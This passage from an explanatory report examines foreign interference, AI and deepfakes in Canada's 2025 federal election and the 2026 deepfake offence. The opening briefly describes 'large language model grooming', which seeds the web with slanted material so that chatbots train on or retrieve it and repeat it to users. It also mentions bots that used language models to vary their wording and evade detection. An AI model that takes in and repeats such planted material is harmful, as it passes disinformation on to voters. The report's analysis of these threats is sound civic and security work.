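At the same briefing, officials warned about "large language model grooming", which means filling the web with slanted material so that AI models train on it, or find it when they search, and repeat it to users. The after-action report lists this warning among the responses to the Russian network but does not say that the network was attempting it. If it was, page views are a poor measure of its reach, because Canadians could have received its claims from a chatbot without visiting the sites. The task force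 published no test of whether chatbots repeated the network's claims.

### What the finding on AI means

Before the election, the task force had judged China "highly likely" to use AI-enabled tools to interfere, in line with CSE's forecast. Afterwards it reported that it had not observed "any significant use of generative AI by hostile state actors", and that their methods were broadly similar to those in previous elections. It described the activity it saw as small in scale and often hard to attribute. Nicole Giles of CSIS gave MPs the same assessment in December (House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs, *Official Report (Hansard), Number 016*, 2025). Describing the activity as small is debatable when articles had at least a million views, unless few of the readers were in Canada.

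Morrison put the finding on AI more strongly when he told the committee on 3 February 2026, "We looked for it and expected it, but did not see it." The word "significant" in the written version leaves room for minor uses. The task force also wrote that most disinformation from abroad, AI-generated or not, had gained little visibility among Canadians, which suggests that some foreign AI content did circulate.

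Morrison's statement is consistent with the many deepfake adverts because he was talking about interference by states. The task force knew about the adverts and had briefed the Panel on several of the scams. It listed them among incidents it had not attributed to a foreign state, and judged them part of a wider trend in fraud rather than foreign interference.

The after-action report is inconsistent on this point. Its conclusion lists scams among the "instances of foreign interference" that the task force observed. Giles and Vanessa Lloyd, the CSIS official who chaired the task force, both repeated the list to MPs. Taken literally, the list would mean that foreign interference made heavy use of deepfakes. The detailed passage is probably the better guide, because it discusses the scams directly. But if the unidentified people who ran the adverts were working for a government, the finding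 on AI would be badly wrong.

The finding also depends on how well officials could detect AI, and they have not explained how they looked for it. A convincing deepfake of a party leader would probably have attracted attention, but if a language model drafted an article for Youli-Youmian or translated a post about Tay, it might have left no visible trace. AI content would also not count as state use if officials could not identify its source, however much of it they saw.

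When an MP asked whether warnings to foreign diplomats had worked, Morrison said officials had few reports of diplomats misbehaving, either because the diplomats had listened or because "they got more clever" and escaped notice. Similarly, few reports of AI use could mean that foreign actors rarely used it or that their use went undetected.

Even so, the result counts against CSE's forecast, because the task force expected to find AI but caught China and Russia interfering by other means. Its report describes no Iranian activity. States probably made little significant use of AI, though their use of it for routine writing and translation remains unknown.

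### The dispute over what to tell the public

Conservative MPs focused less on AI than on what officials had not disclosed. At the 10 February hearing, Cooper argued that the threshold for a public announcement was national, so even serious interference in one riding would not meet it. Lloyd would not say whether Cooper was right, because applying the threshold was the Panel's job. But the Government of Canada had already reported that the Panel considered Don Valley North specifically, and Lloyd later told the committee that the Panel had found no effect on a free and fair election at either the national or the riding level.

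Cooper's criticism is stronger when applied to the Panel's evidence. The Panel cited low online engagement, which cannot measure the effect of a threatening parcel or a visit to a seniors' home. Drouin added that officials had offered Tay private security and that his party had assured them the campaign was continuing. But a campaign can continue even if some of its supporters are too frightened to vote, and officials described no study of turnout in the riding.

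Another Conservative, Blaine Calkins, pointed out that a few hundred votes in a handful of ridings could have given the Liberals a majority. He asked whether Morrison was completely confident that the House of Commons reflected the will of voters without foreign interference. Morrison said he was. Drouin told the same hearing that interference had not risen above its usual level during the campaign. Both were judging from the intelligence, since no one had measured how many votes the operations changed.

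Cooper also asked repeatedly how many other ridings foreign states had targeted, and Grant Jackson, a new Conservative MP, asked whether his was one of them. Lloyd declined to answer. She said officials had to protect their investigations and methods and the privacy of people who reported incidents, and had been careful during the campaign not to amplify foreign messages.

Jackson replied that the election was long over, which weakens the argument about amplification. Cooper wanted only a total, and privacy and continuing investigations are better reasons to withhold the names of ridings than to withhold that number. But a total could still help a foreign intelligence service work out how many of its operations had gone unnoticed.

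Cooper inferred from Lloyd's answers that there had been other targets, but Lloyd did not confirm it. A week earlier, when Cooper asked whether the operation against Tay had extended to others, Morrison said he knew of only three instances, one against Tay and two involving Carney. Lloyd said that party representatives with security clearance had heard about incidents affecting their candidates, and that a committee of parliamentarians with access to secret material could read a classified version of the report. Other MPs and voters cannot check whether the published cases are nearly all of them or only a few.

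Officials did email every candidate on 11 April with advice on interference and how to report it. Tako Van Popta, also a Conservative, could not remember the email, but the committee's Liberal chair searched his inbox during the hearing and found his copy.

### The replacement of the protocol

In 2026 the government replaced the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, the rules the Panel had worked under since 2019. The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* mainly covered when to inform the public. Its replacement, the *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)*, makes the Panel responsible for leading the government's whole response, which can include warning candidates, approaching platforms or foreign governments, and measures to disrupt a threat. The Panel had already worked largely this way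 in 2025, under guidance from the clerk, and Drouin had urged the government to write the practice into the rules.

The directive also provides for a sixth member from outside government, as Hogue had recommended. The Panel had tried to add one in March 2025, but the party and Senate leaders it consulted did not all agree. Under the new rules, the Panel can continue with five members if no one is appointed. The SITE task force has become permanent.

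*Ottawa’s Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that the basic idea is unchanged. It welcomes the C$31.5 million over five years that the government promised Babou's unit alongside its 2026 elections bill. The Panel's threshold for making an announcement remains high. The directive does not require officials to publish the number of ridings targeted and does not mention AI.

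The new directive may also reduce outside scrutiny. The old protocol required an independent review after each election, and the retrospective report contained a promise to make the 2025 review public. The new directive requires the Panel to report on its own decisions but doesn't mention an independent review. The Government of Canada's guide to the new system, *Keeping Canada’s Election Free and Fair*, links to the assessments from 2020 and 2021 but to none for 2025. An independent reviewer with access to the classified report could examine both the decision on Don Valley North and the search for AI.

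## Elections Canada's warnings, the law on deepfakes and the parties' AI platforms

In 2025, officials could warn voters about a deepfake, but it was unclear whether making one broke election law. The version of the *Canada Elections Act* (2019) then in force made it an offence to falsely claim, "with intent to mislead", to be a candidate, an election official or a party's authorised representative, or to cause someone else to make such a claim. It did not mention images or voices, and someone who posts a fake video of a party leader rarely claims to be that leader, so the rule might not have applied.

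### A fake withdrawal under the old wording and the new

The old impersonation rule would not clearly have covered a convincing deepfake, posted by an anonymous account, of a party leader saying she was leaving the race, because the person behind the account had not posed as the leader. Another rule banned material falsely presented as coming from a party or candidate. A fake video with the party's logo, presented as an official announcement, could have broken that rule, but one that looked like a bystander's phone recording probably would not have.

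Someone who made a deepfake of a party leader withdrawing could still have broken the law, because section 92 of the *Canada Elections Act* already banned false statements that a candidate had withdrawn, and party leaders normally stand as candidates. But the law has a gap for deepfakes of leaders announcing policies, such as the one in which Carney announced a ban on older cars, because section 92 does not cover them.

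The *Canada Elections Act* (2026) covers both videos. It is now an offence to create, with intent to mislead, an image "likely to be mistaken for an image of" a protected person, an imitation of their voice that people are likely to take for the real one, or "an audio recording that falsely represents anything said by any of those persons". Distributing such material with the same intent is also an offence.

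### The warnings before the vote

Elections Canada had described this gap five months before the election in *Protecting Against Threats to the Electoral Process* (2024), which Perrault sent to Hogue's inquiry and to Parliament. The report contains 22 recommendations. The main one on deepfakes was to ban misrepresenting key election participants by manipulating their voice or image, while keeping the exemption for parody and satire.

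The agency gave the example of Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes in a fake recording. The leader lost, but Elections Canada said no one could determine how much the recording had contributed. The agency was also worried about AI-run accounts. During the European Parliament election in June 2024, its monitoring team found a network of alleged Russian bots that used language models to vary their wording. This makes bots harder to detect, because identical posts are one of the easiest signs of coordination to spot.

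Elections Canada also wanted a clear marker on all election messages that AI had generated or altered, including text and unpaid posts. This would cover much more than a ban on deepfakes. A campaign would have to label even an honest leaflet if it had used AI to translate it. Fraudsters could ignore the rule, as the people behind the investment adverts ignored Meta's. And if most campaign material carried the marker, voters would learn little from it about what was false.

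A reform bill, C-65, was already before a House of Commons committee. It would have clarified that the impersonation rule applied in any medium, but Elections Canada said the bill's changes did "not address in any way" the threat of deepfakes. CTV News reported in *Chief electoral officer proposes legislative changes to crack down on deepfakes* that Perrault was "hoping to convince" MPs to widen the bill. C-65 died in January 2025, when Trudeau prorogued Parliament.

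As the campaign began, Perrault called deepfakes "a serious concern" and said people tended to overestimate their ability to spot them, MobileSyrup reported in *Elections Canada is working with social media platforms*. He had written to the major platforms, and said X and TikTok had promised to act. The promises were voluntary, and Perrault said only that he hoped the companies would be "true to their word". Elections Canada also ran *ElectoFacts*, a website where people could check claims about elections. Such a site can correct a false polling date, but checking what a politician said about cars or investments is outside Elections Canada's role of providing accurate information about the electoral process.

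The office of the Commissioner of Canada Elections rated AI as a high risk for the election in an internal briefing note obtained by CBC News, and it expected complaints about deepfakes and other uses of the technology. This prediction differed from CSE's because a complaint about AI does not have to involve a foreign state or even a breach of the law. The office later planned to explore using AI in its own work, but a spokesperson told BetaKit that adoption was "still in the early stages" (*Commissioner of Canada Elections will “explore the use” of AI*).

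### The 2026 deepfake offence

The government introduced Bill C-25, the *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), on 26 March 2026. The House of Commons supported it unanimously, and it received royal assent on 18 June. The deepfake offence took effect that day. Changes to election law normally don't apply to an election called within six months of their passage, but the act waived that delay for the offence.

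The offence protects party leaders, candidates, people seeking a nomination or a party's leadership, and those planning to run. It also protects election officials, the Commissioner and people authorised to act for a party or candidate. The old list did not mention leadership contestants, so Carney was not clearly protected while running for the Liberal leadership in early 2025, before he held any elected office.

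The Government of Canada's backgrounder describes the offence as requiring intent to mislead voters, but the enacted text says only "with intent to mislead". A prosecutor does not have to show that the accused wanted to influence the election, that AI made the fake, that a foreign state was involved or that anyone changed their vote. This makes the offence easier to prove, because investigators of the 2025 cases found those points the hardest to establish.

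The maximum penalty is a fine of C$50,000 and five years in prison, or C$20,000 and one year if prosecutors use the simpler summary procedure. The *Strong and Free Elections Act* also raised the maximum administrative penalties, which the Commissioner can impose without a trial, to C$25,000 for individuals and C$100,000 for organisations. These administrative penalties do not apply to deepfakes, although the government promoted the deepfake rules and the higher penalties together. The Commissioner must either prosecute or use a milder measure, such as a compliance agreement, in which the offender agrees to obey the law.

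Parliament adopted Elections Canada's main proposal on deepfakes but left out most of what the agency had asked of platforms and AI companies.

| Elections Canada's 2024 recommendation | Result in the 2026 act |
|---|---|
| Ban deceptive manipulation of a key participant's voice or image | Adopted |
| Protect party leaders and contestants for nominations and leadership | Adopted |
| Apply the impersonation rules outside Canada and between elections | Adopted |
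| Ban known falsehoods meant to undermine trust in an election | Partly adopted: the speaker must intend to affect the results or disrupt the election |
| Label AI-generated election messages | Not adopted |
| Require chatbots to direct voters to official voting information | Not adopted |
| Require platforms to publish their policies on misleading election content | Not adopted |

Witnesses had warned MPs about some of these omissions. In *House of Commons Testimony*, published by CSDI, a democracy research centre at the University of British Columbia, a witness called the deepfake amendments appropriate but compared the bill to a "security patch" for software that needed a larger update. The remaining gaps included chatbot errors and AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

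On 3 November 2026, Perrault told MPs that voters were now more likely to ask AI agents than to visit Elections Canada's website for candidates' names or polling locations, according to The Canadian Press' *Elections chief issues warning about AI’s influence on voters* (2026). The agents' answers are sometimes wrong, so a voter can go to the wrong place even if no one intended to deceive them. The new offences would not apply in that case because they require intent. Perrault called for labels that distinguish official information from AI-generated material, The Canadian Press reported. A label would not correct a wrong address, but a link to the official site, which he had proposed in 2024, would let the voter check it.

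### Would it have caught the 2025 fakes?

The new offence is not retroactive, but it would cover future investment adverts like the fake CBC report from 2025, because the fraudsters copied a party leader's face and voice and plainly meant to mislead viewers. It would apply even if the aim was money rather than votes.

The rule would not cover other parts of the same fraud. It would exclude the deepfakes of Rosemary Barton and Elon Musk, because neither has a protected role, and the pictures of Doug Ford with a black eye, because he leads a provincial party. It would also exclude a written article with invented quotations from Singh, which is neither an image nor a recording. The separate rule on misleading publications covers material that purports to come from a party, a candidate or an election official, so it does not protect the CBC's name and logo either.

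The biggest obstacle is finding the people responsible. The offence now applies outside Canada, and the Commissioner can share information with foreign governments under formal agreements. A judge can order a witness to hand over records, which might show who paid for an advert. There is no time limit for bringing charges. But the Commissioner's new power to summon witnesses without going to a judge covers only breaches that carry administrative penalties, so it cannot be used against deepfakes.

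During a campaign, the Commissioner can also ask a court for an injunction. The application must name a person or organisation and usually requires at least 48 hours' notice, though a court can waive this in urgent cases. That would be little use against anonymous fraudsters who kept reposting altered videos. The act would have given investigators a clearer charge to bring, but probably would not have stopped the adverts, because it does not require platforms to verify who buys them.

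The deepfake of Carney banning older cars fits the law's wording almost perfectly, but intent would be harder to prove. Its maker could cite the AI label on the TikTok post as evidence of honesty, and people who believed the video and shared unlabelled copies did not intend to mislead anyone.

The act probably covers the AI-made pictures of Carney in a pool with Jeffrey Epstein. But while it covers recordings that misrepresent what a person said, it has no equivalent rule for pictures that misrepresent what a person did. If someone pasted a genuine photograph of a leader into a false scene, a defence lawyer could argue that viewers were right to think it showed the leader. A court might reject that argument because the whole picture is fake, but Elections Canada's proposed wording, "any misrepresentations" involving a manipulated voice or image, would have made the argument harder to make.

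None of the three foreign operations that officials described in 2025 would have broken the deepfake rule, because officials reported no fake voices or images in them. The act also bans undue foreign influence, and the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-25* (2026) extended that ban to party leadership contests, including spending by a foreign state to promote or oppose a contestant. But the ban does not apply if the foreign state only publishes news or commentary, whatever the cost. A WeChat account like the one that targeted Chrystia Freeland during the Liberal leadership race might fall under that exception.

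### The free-expression objection

Critics worry that the offence could deter legitimate political speech. MyParliament, a website that summarises bills, warns that judging satire is subjective and that an aggressive commissioner could go after memes and ordinary attack adverts. The wording gives this concern some support, because the accused must establish that the material was "manifestly" parody or satire, so a joke that many viewers missed could be risky. MPs did fix one flaw in the original bill by adding audio recordings to the defence.

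In the Senate of Canada's debate on the *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor replied that it would not prohibit opinion, criticism, advocacy, satire or parody. She said it targeted deliberate efforts to deceive Canadians "about the electoral process itself". That fairly describes the new offence of spreading false statements about voting, but the deepfake offence is broader and covers a fake of a leader talking about anything, including taxes or cars.

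A better answer to the critics is that the defence matters only after prosecutors have proved an intent to mislead and a likeness that people would probably mistake for the real person. Most memes would meet neither condition. Realistic attack adverts are harder to judge. If a party used an AI copy of a rival's voice to read something the rival had really written, listeners might think the recording was genuine. A clear label would make intent hard to prove, so the offence gives campaigns a reason to label realistic fakes even though Parliament did not require it.

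### AI promises and the government's record

The 2025 campaign had no specific rules or guardrails for the parties' own use of AI, according to *Parties head into election campaign with no rules and little transparency*, a news summary on Ground News. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, had lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January, as had Bill C-65.

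The Liberals, who won the election, treated AI in their platform mainly as a source of economic growth. They promised small and medium-sized businesses a 20% tax credit for adopting AI, faster construction of data centres and more support for the national AI institutes. They also promised to make it a crime to distribute sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. This idea had support across party lines. In 2024 the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner had introduced a bill that would have banned such images.

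Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025. Solomon soon said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. The November 2025 budget set aside about C$926 million over five years for public AI computing infrastructure. In December the government introduced Bill C-16, which would extend the offence of sharing intimate images without consent to cover deepfakes. CSE had expected the sharing of such deepfakes to continue unless the law changed.

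In its AI strategy, the government recognises that deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation have "direct implications for elections", according to BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*. Morrison and Drouin had told MPs earlier in 2026 that deepfakes were likely to affect the next federal election. Bill C-25 is the government's most concrete response so far. Its Senate sponsor called it "the floor" and suggested that future parliaments consider disclosure rules and watermarks, which are signals built into AI-made content to help people identify it.
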